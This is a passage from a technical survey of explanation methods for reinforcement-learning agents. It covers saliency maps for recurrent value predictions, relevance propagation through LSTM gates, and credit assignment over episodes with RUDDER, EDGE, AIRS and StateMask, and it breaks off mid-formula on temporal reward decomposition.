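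Neighboring frames also show nearly the same thing, so hiding the ball in only one of them may change nothing, just as hiding one of two exits changed nothing in the earlier example. Hiding the object throughout a stretch of frames avoids this problem. The rerun also uses the recorded later frames, which followed from the actions the agent actually took. If the agent had seen the altered frame, it might have acted differently and seen different later frames. Keeping the recording fixed is the right way to study V as a function of its inputs, but it may produce a sequence the agent would never encounter.

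Gradients require much less computation. A single backward pass through all the time steps gives ∂Vₜ/∂oₖ for every earlier frame k, so each frame gets its own map.

A researcher can also alter the hidden state, for example by shrinking it or setting it to zero. The resulting change in the prediction shows how strongly it depends on memory, but not which frame or object the remembered information came from. The hidden state may also contain something that was never on the screen, such as a plan for the next few moves, and a map of past pixels cannot show this.

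### Why gradients to early frames shrink

The chain rule gives the gradient of the prediction at step T with respect to the frame at an earlier step t:

∂V_T/∂oₜ = ∂V_T/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂oₜ

Each factor in the parentheses is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each number in the new hidden state changes with each number in the previous one. The product has one factor for every step between the frame and the prediction. If every factor shrinks the gradient, the gradient falls exponentially with the number of steps.

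In the running-average example, every Jacobian is 0.8. The gradient for the frame k steps back is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8ᵏ, which is 2 for the current frame, 0.21 for the frame 10 steps back, and 0.02, or about 1 percent of the current frame's gradient, for the frame 20 steps back. Factors above 1 make the gradient grow with distance, and a factor of 1.1 per step would make it almost seven times larger over 20 steps.

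An LSTM has memory cells that can slow this decay. At each step, a cell's content is

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

where zₜ is the new signal, the input gate iₜ sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old content stays. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1. A signal that stays in the cell is multiplied by the forget gate at every step. With a forget gate of 0.8, about 1 percent is again left after 20 steps. With 0.99, 82 percent is left after 20 steps and 37 percent after 100.

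In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derived the decay for LSTMs, called it vanishing saliency, and concluded that the forget gate controls it. Their approximation makes the decay look faster than it is because it includes the output gate and the slope of the tanh function at every step. A signal that stays in the cell passes through both only once, when the network reads it out.

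### Forgotten inputs and missed inputs

In the running-average network, a tiny gradient is correct. Hiding the item in a single frame from 20 steps ago changes V by just 0.02, because almost nothing of that frame remains in the network's memory.

A memory that works like a switch gives a different result:

mₜ = tanh(5(mₜ₋₁ + xₜ)), Vₜ = 10mₜ

The memory m starts at 0, and a key appears in one frame only. In that frame m jumps to 0.9999, and it stays there because tanh(5 × 0.9999) is again 0.9999. Twenty steps later V is still 10. Hiding the key in that one frame and rerunning the network gives V = 0, so the whole prediction depends on the key. But tanh is almost flat at this point, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.0009. One step after the key disappears, the gradient with respect to the key is already below 0.00001, and the gradient map is blank.

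In theory, integrated gradients solve this, because the scores must add up to the full change of 10, but a numerical approximation can still fail. Twenty steps after the key appears, even a key faded to a thousandth of its brightness is enough to turn the switch on, so almost all of the change happens at the very start of the path from the baseline. A program that samples the gradient at 300 evenly spaced midpoints misses this change and gives the key a score near 0. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in V would reveal the error.

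Ismail and colleagues' own data contain both forgotten and missed inputs. They created sequences of random noise with 100 time steps and 100 features each, then added 1 to a block of features in one class and subtracted 1 from it in the other. LSTMs learned to tell the classes apart, and the researchers compared the gradient maps with the original sequences. They did the same for LSTMs modified with their method, input-cell attention.

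| Block's position | LSTM accuracy | LSTM map overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The accuracy figures suggest that the ordinary LSTM's saliency map failed for the middle block but not for the early one, although Ismail and colleagues present both results as the same failure. With the early block, the LSTM's accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It had learned almost nothing from the block, so a map that leaves it dark is roughly right. With the middle block, the LSTM was right 98.6 percent of the time. Since the rest of the sequence was noise, it must have used the block, and the map missed it. The overlap scores are useful only for comparison, because they count the noise as part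 of the target and even a perfect map would score below 1.

Their test on brain scans gives further evidence that an LSTM can rely on inputs that its gradient map ranks too low. An LSTM learned to identify which task a person was doing from a recording that ended with a rest period. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 percent of the LSTM's top-scoring features came from that period. Removing the top tenth of features according to the LSTM's own map lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the top tenth according to the modified network's map lowered it by 6 percent.

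Input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at each step, instead of only the newest one. A small trained attention module sets the weights. Gradients then have a direct path from the final step to every earlier input, without having to pass through the whole chain of hidden states. But this creates a different network, which may rely on different inputs. In the table, the modified network solved the early-block task that the ordinary one could not. Its maps therefore can't explain an existing agent's value predictions, and a researcher would have to train a new agent with the module built in.

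Saliency methods can still fail when there is a direct path. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) compared saliency methods on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and found them generally unreliable at identifying important features over time. It attributes most of the failure to handling time steps and features together. Scoring each time step first, and then the features within it, improved the maps substantially.

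### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use gradients, but it needs a new rule for LSTMs. Its standard rule divides a sum among its terms. LSTM gates multiply signals, however, and there is no obvious way to divide a product among its factors. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the result is 2, and either the gate or the signal could get the credit.

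*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compared several rules for dividing relevance between a gate and its signal. "LRP-all" gives all the relevance to the signal, on the grounds that gates are meant to control information, not carry it. "LRP-half" splits the relevance equally, and "LRP-prop" divides it in proportion to the inputs of the gate and the signal.

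Under LRP-all, a signal that entered the cell k steps ago gets relevance in proportion to

(fₜ · fₜ₋₁ · … · fₜ₋ₖ₊₁) · pₜ₋ₖ

where pₜ₋ₖ is the amount that the input gate let in. The relevance of old inputs thus fades with the forget gates, like the gradient. Here the fading reflects how much of the old signal is still in the cell. The formula assumes that each signal depends only on the current input, which is not true of a standard LSTM.

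Arras and colleagues tested the rules against a known answer by training LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence. Each marked number's relevance should rise with its value, or fall if the network subtracts it. They averaged the results over 50 trained networks.

On addition, LRP-all, occlusion and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the input's value) all gave correlations above 0.999 and put more than 99 percent of the total score on the two numbers. LRP-prop put only 18 percent there. On subtraction, LRP-all and gradient × input still worked, but occlusion put 25 percent of its score on the two numbers and the rest on irrelevant ones. A companion paper, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), suggests that occlusion failed because the network had always seen two marked numbers in training and its output became unreliable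 when one was missing. Blacking out a ball in an earlier frame could make a game-playing agent's predictions unreliable in the same way, and its hidden state would carry the error into later frames.

LRP-all looks like the best of the rules except when the network uses a gate to store information. Arras and colleagues also built a simple game in which an agent moves left and right along a line, collecting coins. Coins count only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag, and the reward comes at the end. They trained an LSTM to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, then divided its prediction among the steps. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance because the moneybag opened the input gate of a cell that counted coins, and LRP-all never passes relevance through a gate. LRP-half and LRP-prop did assign relevance to the moneybag.

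The predicted return in this example resembles a product, b × n, where b is 1 if the agent has the moneybag and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of coins collected afterward. With b = 1 and n = 3, the prediction is 3. LRP-all gives the coins 3 and the moneybag 0, although the prediction would be 0 without the moneybag. LRP-half gives each 1.5, as do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. Gradient × input gives each 3, for a total of 6. In value prediction, one event often determines whether later ones earn anything, so a rule that ignores gates can leave out the most important moment in the episode. RUDDER, a method for agents with delayed rewards, relies on dividing predictions among events in this way.

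Arras and colleagues also report that LRP-all did worse on arithmetic when the LSTM had more memory cells, perhaps because such networks store numbers in their gates too. A game-playing agent may have hundreds of cells, so success with one cell is weak evidence of how well LRP-all would work on such an agent.

### Networks built by hand

Training a network does not show how it solves its task, so a strange saliency map might correctly describe a strange solution. Hao (2020) avoided this uncertainty in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting every weight by hand. One LSTM checks whether a string contains more a's than b's, using its memory cell as a counter. Another reads a string of brackets, keeps the unclosed ones in a stack and predicts which bracket must close next.

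Two further LSTMs detect pairs of letters, such as an a followed at any distance by a b, and always give the right answer. One counts letters and pairs. The other simulates a state machine, erasing its memory at each step and writing the new state and the latest letter.

| Method | More a's than b's | Letter pairs, counters | Letter pairs, state machine | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Right signs, uneven sizes | Misses repeated letters | Erratic | Inconsistent |
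| Gradient | All zero | Favors late letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| Gradient × input | As expected | Misses repeated letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| Integrated gradients | As expected | Close to the best possible | Erratic | All zero |
| LRP | Sometimes zero | Misses the first letter of a pair | Last letter only | Finds the right bracket |

Hao also repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. With integrated gradients, this meant deleting an average of 47.5 percent of the string for the counter network, close to the minimum of 42.7 percent. For the state machine, it meant deleting 94.9 percent, about the same as when deleting letters at random. The researcher would have needed to know how the network worked before choosing the method.

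LRP produced blank maps when the string so far contained equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter was then at zero. A memory cell holding zero receives zero relevance, and dividing that relevance among the earlier signals would mean dividing zero by zero. LRP adds a small constant to avoid this, which makes all the earlier scores zero. When Hao set the gates to about 0.98 instead of almost exactly 1, the counter no longer returned exactly to zero and blank maps became rare, but the network's accuracy fell to 90 percent. In a game-playing agent, an enemy and a bonus item might cancel out in the same memory cell and both disappear from the map.

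Occlusion's strange maps of the state machine are partly correct. Replacing a letter with zeros resets this network to its starting state, so the score shows whether the remaining letters alone would give the same answer. The score accurately measures the effect of the replacement, but not the effect of the letter being absent, which is what most people would take it to mean.

### Agents that play games

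Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and arithmetic networks that give one answer at the end of a sequence. An agent predicts a value at every step, usually from frames that barely differ from the ones before, so the error rates in these tests do not apply to agents. The chain rule still applies, as it does to any recurrent network, and so do the reasons for failure, including flat activation functions, gates that store information, and replacement inputs unlike anything in training. Methods that fail on a tiny LSTM with a known answer need checking before anyone uses them on an agent, and even those that pass may fail on an agent.

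Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, provide the closest test on value predictions. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including gated recurrent networks, a state-space model (a recurrent network with simpler, mostly linear updates) and a transformer. They computed the gradients of the Q-values with respect to every earlier frame. Each of their ten games has one version that shows the agent everything it needs and another that hides part of it. In the fully visible version, the best possible value depends only on the current frame, so earlier frames should not matter.

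Early frames mattered in every game and for every kind of memory. A significant share of the gradient fell on the first two-thirds of the episode, even though the networks had a connection that let them bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing." It is nearly the opposite of vanishing saliency, and it shows that networks with memory do not always give early frames near-zero saliency.

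The shares are limited evidence. They add up to 1 by construction, so they do not show how much the Q-values would change, and many tiny gradients can add up to a large share over a long stretch of frames. An agent's value can also legitimately depend on its past, even when the screen shows everything, because its expected return depends on its future actions, which may depend on its memory. But Wang and colleagues also found the smearing in an agent trained on the pole-balancing task CartPole with a discount factor of 0. That agent predicts only the next reward, so its future actions make no difference.

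They also tested the dependence directly by adding noise to one early frame and rerunning the network on the recorded episode. In CartPole, a single noisy frame could alter the relative Q-values enough to change the selected action 50 and even 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few frames, which adds no unfamiliar images, also disturbed later decisions. The gradient maps therefore correctly showed that old frames affected the network. A person who concluded from them that the method was broken would have mistaken a flaw in the agent for a flaw in the method.

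Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce such gradients to the average number of steps an agent looks back. They weight each past frame by the size of its Jacobian and check the result on tasks where the correct range is known, such as repeating the observation from exactly k steps ago. For k = 10, agents with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, had an average range of 12.2 steps. For k = 1 it was 8.4 steps, far too long for agents that did the task almost perfectly.

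Much of the excess comes from the formula. It averages a frame's influence over all later outputs but measures the distance to the end of the window. For a network that perfectly repeats the previous observation over a window of 32 steps, it gives

31 / (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/31) ≈ 7.7

instead of 1. Cutting off the history is a more direct check. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the last few observations, the GRU agents did best at this task with just two.

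These measurements concern the action output. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the value output often has a longer range because it reflects more distant rewards, but they give no figures and leave measuring policy and value separately to future work. The claim is plausible, and if it holds, a saliency map of the current frame would explain less of the value prediction than of the action.

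Attention weights offer another way to look back at past frames in transformer agents. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, trained such agents on Atari games. One design compressed each frame into a single vector before the transformer processed it, so the attention weights could show which past frames received attention but not which objects in them. As with attention within a single frame, the weights do not show whether the attended information affected the value prediction.

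### Shrinking the memory by one percent

Greydanus and colleagues tested the memory of their Atari agents by shrinking the whole LSTM cell state by 1 percent and measuring how much the policy changed. They shrank the cell state instead of blurring it because memory cells have no spatial arrangement. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball touched the paddle. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders.

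Greydanus and colleagues called their results preliminary and doubted that they show the agent using its memory of the ball's path when it has to hit the ball. They pointed out that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A mistake just before contact can lose the point and is harder to correct than one made when the ball is far away. Shrinking the image features by 1 percent at the same moments would be a useful control. If the response peaked at the same time, the original peak would not be evidence of any special role for memory.

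Like a gradient, a 1 percent change can also miss a memory on which the whole prediction depends. In the switch example, shrinking m from 0.9999 to 0.99 before the next step has almost no effect because tanh pushes it back to 0.9999, but setting m to zero would lower V from 10 to 0. Greydanus and colleagues recorded only the policy's response, so their results do not show when the critic's value prediction relied on memory.

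## Dividing a predicted return over an episode

The methods in the previous section attribute one value prediction to the frames that came before it. A return predictor is a separate model that learns from recordings of finished episodes and their outcomes to predict an episode's return from its sequence of states and actions. Researchers divide the predicted return among the steps to find out which ones account for the outcome.

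### Credit as a change in the forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed such a method for agents whose reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. An LSTM reads the episode step by step and predicts the final return at every step. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction:

cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the prediction after step t, and g₀ is 0. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and earns a reward of 1 when the door opens.

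| Step | Event | Predicted return | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the room | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Walks toward the key | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Picks up the key | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Walks to the door | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | Opens the door | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to the last prediction because the sum telescopes. Each earlier prediction enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(0.2 − 0) + (0.2 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.8) + (1.0 − 0.8) = 1.0

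If the last prediction were 0.9 and the real return 1, RUDDER would add the missing 0.1 as an extra reward at the end. The agent then trains on the redistributed rewards instead of the original, delayed reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the ideal credit for a step is the difference between consecutive Q-values, assuming that the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting. That difference has two parts:

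Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the agent's action. The second is the luck of the previous move, or how much better the new state is than the agent could have expected. If a chest contains the key half the time, finding it there earns positive credit and finding the chest empty earns negative credit, although opening it was an equally good decision either way. A step can therefore get a lot of credit even if the agent did not make an especially good decision.

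### Why RUDDER subtracts predictions

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered dividing the predicted return among the steps with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. They objected that these methods use the whole sequence, so later events can change an earlier step's share. Picking up the key might receive a credit of 0.6 in one episode and 0.3 in another because of what happened afterward, which makes the credit a noisy training signal. The difference between consecutive predictions depends only on what has happened so far. It also cancels errors that both predictions share, so a predictor that is 0.1 too high at steps 3 and 4 still gives step 4 the right credit.

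They rejected plain gradients because these measure the effect of slightly changing an action, not what the action contributed, and because gradients can vanish or explode over long sequences. These are good reasons for choosing a training signal, but they do not show that subtraction best describes what the predictor uses.

Avoiding false credit is another reason to use an LSTM. A feed-forward network has to estimate the return afresh from every state and action. If the true expected return stays at 0.8 as the agent walks down a corridor, but the network outputs 0.75, 0.85 and 0.78, the second and third steps get credits of 0.10 and −0.07 when both should be zero. An LSTM can store the information that the agent has the key and keep its prediction steady until something important happens. Its consecutive predictions also rely on much the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and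 cancel when subtracted. Subtracting successive outputs of an agent's own critic would carry the same risk if the critic is a feed-forward network.

### When a late frame takes the credit

Suppose the game displays a small key in the corner of the screen from the moment the agent picks it up. The predictor can then use the corner of the last frame alone to predict the return. Its predictions might be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, which gives the last step a credit of 0.8 and the step that fetched the key nothing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. It can arise whenever later states record what the agent did earlier, as they must in a game where the final state determines the reward.

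The credits still add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. They also describe this predictor correctly, because its forecast did change at the last frame. The mistake is to read them as an explanation of why the agent succeeded.

RUDDER's remedy is to give the network the differences between consecutive states and actions, so the key in the corner shows up in the input only at the step when it appears. Requiring a prediction at every step should help too, since a network that relies on the last frame does badly on all the earlier ones. On Atari games, however, the LSTM received the full current frame along with the difference between two frames. The remedy was therefore only partial, because anything that stayed on the screen was still available to the LSTM.

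### Faster learning as evidence

Arjona-Medina and colleagues evaluated RUDDER mainly by how fast agents learned from its credits. In one of their three artificial tasks, which has a known answer, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points at once but gains 150 at the end, while any other opening gains 50 points immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening faster than every competing method, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. It also outperformed them on a task with a bomb to defuse and on one where a single early choice precedes a long series of random events.

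Such fast learning suggests that the credit reached the two moves that matter. But the experiment measured learning time, not the credits, and an agent can learn from credits that are wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any redistribution that preserves each episode's total return leaves the best policies unchanged, but a poor division of credit still slows learning.

The results on 52 Atari games are weaker. PPO agents with RUDDER learned faster than the same agents without it on 32 games and slower on 20. Their final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time. The gains were larger on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In an example episode of one of these games, Bowling, credit went to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.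 The researchers warn that redistribution can add spurious rewards and that the LSTM, which processed only 500 frames at a time on Atari, has trouble with very long sequences.

Faster learning is indirect evidence that the credits are useful. To test whether they are faithful to the predictor, a researcher would have to alter the predictor's inputs and compare the resulting changes in its output with the credits.

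### A separate predictor

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a return predictor would not explain the agent's own value prediction. The predictor is a separate network, and it learns to use whatever correlates with the outcome. It might rely on the score counter or an opponent's posture even if the agent ignores both.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) introduces the *Deep State Identifier*, which uses two networks. One predicts the return from the states of an episode, and the other learns a mask that keeps as few states as possible while still letting the first predict the return. The risk is that the mask could keep only a final frame displaying the score, which would predict the return very well without explaining how the agent achieved it.

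Predictors of this kind also learn only from the episodes they get. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that the fidelity of such explanations depends heavily on the quality of the collected episodes, and that the explanations are limited for states outside those episodes. For example, if the agent almost always fetches the key, the predictor has few chances to learn what happens without it.

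### Replaying episodes with random actions

A more direct test is to change what the agent does at the supposedly important steps and see whether the outcome changes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced such a test in *EDGE*, along with a new predictor. The predictor has access to the states, actions and rewards but not to the agent's policy or value network. A recurrent network encodes the steps, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related points vary together, captures similarities between steps and between episodes. A linear formula then predicts the final reward, and its weights serve as the importance scores. In the version they tested, the weights are the same for every episode, so a given step number gets the same importance score in all of them.

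The replay test has four steps:

1. Take the K steps with the highest scores and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Make the agent act at random throughout the run.
4. Let the agent's own policy finish the game, and record how much the final reward has changed.

If the agent has a recurrent network, it still receives the observations during the random actions, so its memory has no gap. The fidelity score is

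log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. A run of 10 steps in a 200-step episode that changes the reward by half the maximum scores log(0.05) − log(0.5), or about −2.3. A run of 2 steps that changes it by only a tenth of the maximum gets the same score. The measure therefore rewards short runs as well as large effects, and a method can get a short run simply because its top steps are scattered.

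Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with RUDDER, with gradient saliency on a recurrent return predictor, and with two networks that have built-in importance weights (an attention network and Rationale Net). The saliency baseline used the best-scoring of several gradient methods, which included integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. EDGE had the best fidelity in Pong and in two simulated contests between robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

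They also identified 30 steps that were commonly important in 2,000 games the agent had won, and made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Game | RUDDER | Recurrent saliency | Attention | Rationale Net | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.9 | −30.3 | −25.3 | −29.2 | −65.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −32.5 | −29.3 | −33.9 | −30.0 | −35.1 |
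| Kick-And-Defend | −21.8 | −37.9 | −41.2 | −7.1 | −43.5 |

EDGE leads clearly only in Pong. In the other two games, its lead over attention is smaller than the variation between runs. The figures also compare the methods only with one another. Thirty random actions might do considerable damage at any point in an episode, so a drop of 30 points does not show that a method found important steps.

Another of their experiments tests more directly what the agent uses. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent can make the agent lose by deliberately falling over in front of it. Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the agent at the steps each method marked in lost games. This raised the win rate by 35.3 points with EDGE's steps, 12.7 with recurrent saliency's and 8.5 with RUDDER's. Seeing the opponent at those steps evidently affected the agent's behavior, but the experiment did not measure its value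 prediction.

### AIRS and a comparison with random steps

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added the missing control, a comparison with randomly chosen steps. Its measure is the change in reward after random actions at the steps the explanation selected, divided by the change after random actions at the randomly chosen steps. A result of 1 means the explanation did no better than chance.

AIRS predicts the final reward as a sum over steps:

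r = Σₜ θ(xₜ) · g(xₜ) + b

Here xₜ is a recurrent network's summary of the episode up to step t, and θ and g are two other networks. The importance score is the size of θ alone. A step with θ = 2 and g = 0 ranks above one with θ = 1 and g = 3, even though the first adds nothing to the predicted reward and the second adds 3. A term in the training objective pushes θ to behave like a gradient, so the score is more like a measure of sensitivity than a share of the return.

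Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on simulated driving, malware modification, cryptocurrency mining and two versions of an attack on a computer network. They averaged the results over 500 episodes and repeated the test ten times. AIRS had the highest score in all five settings. The exact figures they give are for the setting with the smallest gaps, an attack on a randomly connected network:

| Method for choosing the step | Change in reward | Relative to random steps |
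|---|---|---|
| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.07 |
| Highlights (agent's value function) | 1,491 | 1.03 |
| Attention | 1,487 | 1.03 |
| Random | 1,444 | 1.00 |
| Trust (agent's value function) | 1,421 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1,395 | 0.97 |
| Linear regression | 1,395 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 1,393 | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 1,346 | 0.93 |

All three gradient methods, applied to a recurrent return predictor, did worse than picking a step at random. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of gradient methods on long episodes to vanishing saliency. That could explain this result, but so could the predictor's reliance on cues unrelated to the agent's choices, and the replay results don't show which explanation is correct.

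Some of the success in other settings came from a filter that Yu and colleagues applied to every method. Before ranking the steps, it kept only the half of the episode that correlated best with the final reward. Without this filter, every method's score in the mining task fell sharply. The test also stopped working when they randomized too many actions. With 6 of 15 mining steps or 30 percent of the driving steps randomized, every method scored below 1, perhaps because so many random actions end an episode early wherever they occur.

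A researcher could measure the effects directly, without a return predictor, by randomizing the action at each step in turn. Yu and colleagues found that this took almost six days for 500 driving episodes, while AIRS took 13 minutes, including its training.

They also used a replay to check a surprising explanation, in which AIRS marked a step in the middle of a failed network attack. When they replaced the action at that step with a random one, the agent went on to capture the whole network. The original agent had been attacking machines it already controlled, and the researchers traced this to two flaws in the simulator's rewards, which rewarded such attacks and did not penalize time. Fixing both flaws and training a new agent raised the success rate from 80.5 to 92.5 percent on the random network. The replay is good evidence that the marked step mattered in that episode, regardless of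 what the predictor had relied on to find it.

### Learning which actions don't matter

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second agent, the mask, instead of a return predictor. At each step, the mask decides whether the original agent follows its policy or takes a random action. It learns to randomize as many actions as possible while keeping the average return close to the original. The steps it doesn't randomize count as important. Across ten games, masking changed the average return by a mean of 5.2 percent and by at most 15 percent.

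They then forced random actions at the 10 percent of steps that each method ranked highest. The table again shows the change in win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE | Highest value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
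| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

The "highest value" method ranks steps by the size of V. In Pong, its top steps hardly mattered. V can be high because the agent has almost won the point, in which case its next action makes little difference. LazyMDP ranks steps by how far the best action's Q-value exceeds the average Q-value, and its steps mattered much more. The paddle game in the first section showed the same difference between what affects the value and what affects the choice of action. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the "highest value" method's poor result to value functions giving similar outputs for neighboring states and so not separating them well.

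StateMask's lead is less surprising given that its training objective is nearly the same as the test. It learns which actions can be replaced with random ones without changing the return, and the test measures how much random actions change the return. The results also depend on the setup. EDGE lowered the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass by 35 points in its own paper, where the attack covered a fixed 30 steps, but by less than 3 points here.

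Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss steps whose effects offset each other. If randomizing one action lowers the return by 1 point and randomizing another raises it by 1 point, the mask can randomize both without changing the return, and both look unimportant. *RICE* (2024) builds on StateMask to help agents improve after their training has stalled. It reports similar fidelity with much more efficient training.

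### Credit and replay can disagree

A replay and a change in the forecast measure different things. In the key-and-door episode, the forecast rose by 0.6 when the agent picked up the key. But if a replay forces a random action at that moment, the agent can pick up the key one step later and still open the door. The return stays at 1, so the replay shows no effect.

The opposite can happen at step 4. Suppose the agent walks past a pit, and one of its four actions would make it fall in and end the episode. The agent reliably avoids the pit, so the forecast stays at 0.8 and the step gets no credit, even though a random action there lowers the average return by 0.25.

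Both measurements are correct in both cases, so a poor replay score does not prove that the credits misdescribe the prediction, and a good score does not prove that the agent's value output depends on the marked steps.

Replays are also noisy, because the game and the agent may involve chance. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured this noise with a language model that carried out household tasks in a text game. At each of 172 steps, Zhang replayed the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the procedure with new random seeds. The effect of a step was the success rate with the original action minus the average rate with the alternatives.

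The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. This could happen if a few steps had large effects and most had almost none, so that the order of those with little effect was left to chance. Rankings within a single episode agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60, though 14 of the 43 episodes had too many ties to calculate one. An average over hundreds of episodes can still show that one method is better than another, even if the ranking of steps within any one episode is unreliable.

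Zhang also shows why random steps are a necessary control. In 30 failed episodes, Zhang chose the step where the model had given its own words the lowest probability and replaced the action with the alternative that had done best in earlier replays. The success rate was 8.5 points higher than after repeating the original action, but only 3.3 points higher (uncertainty range −2.1 to 13.3) than after the same procedure at a randomly chosen step. Much of the benefit may have come from picking a good alternative, regardless of the step.

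### Splitting a value by future time step

Return predictors divide an outcome among the steps that led to it. A value prediction can also be divided among the future steps where reward is expected.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, use a drone with two routes as an example. Going down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each, one at a time. Going up, it reaches a chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which look much alike. Their parts do not:

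- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Temporal reward decomposition makes the network output such a list for each action. The first N entries are the expected discounted rewards at the next N steps, and the last entry covers all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. For long episodes, each entry can cover several steps.

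Each entry in the list needs its own training target. The first entry's target is the actual reward. Each middle entry's target is the discounted value of the preceding entry in the next state's list. The last entry's target is the discounted sum of that list's final two entries. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the entries did not converge to the expected rewards, because many lists have the same sum. For the same reason, an ordinary agent's Q-value is not enough to recover the list.

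Each part of the predicted return can have its own saliency map, which is more specific than a map of the total. Suppose a bonus item raises the reward expected in the next five steps by 1 but leads the agent into danger, which lowers the expected later reward by 1. Hiding the item leaves the Q-value unchanged, so a perturbation map of the total would not highlight it. Separate maps for the near and distant rewards would both highlight it.

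However, these maps would describe a retrained agent. Towers and colleagues started with trained DQN agents and trained new networks to imitate their choices while learning the longer output. On Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the new agents scored close to the originals, so the change does little harm to play. But the individual entries could still be inaccurate, and the new network could predict value from different features than the old one.

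Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, checked the entries themselves. Their method leaves the agent alone and trains a separate explainer to predict what will happen h steps after a given action. The outcome can be a reward or an event, in which case the prediction is a probability. The explainer learns the expected total up to each future step, and subtracting consecutive totals gives the amount for each step:

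γʰOₕ = Qₕ − Qₕ₋₁

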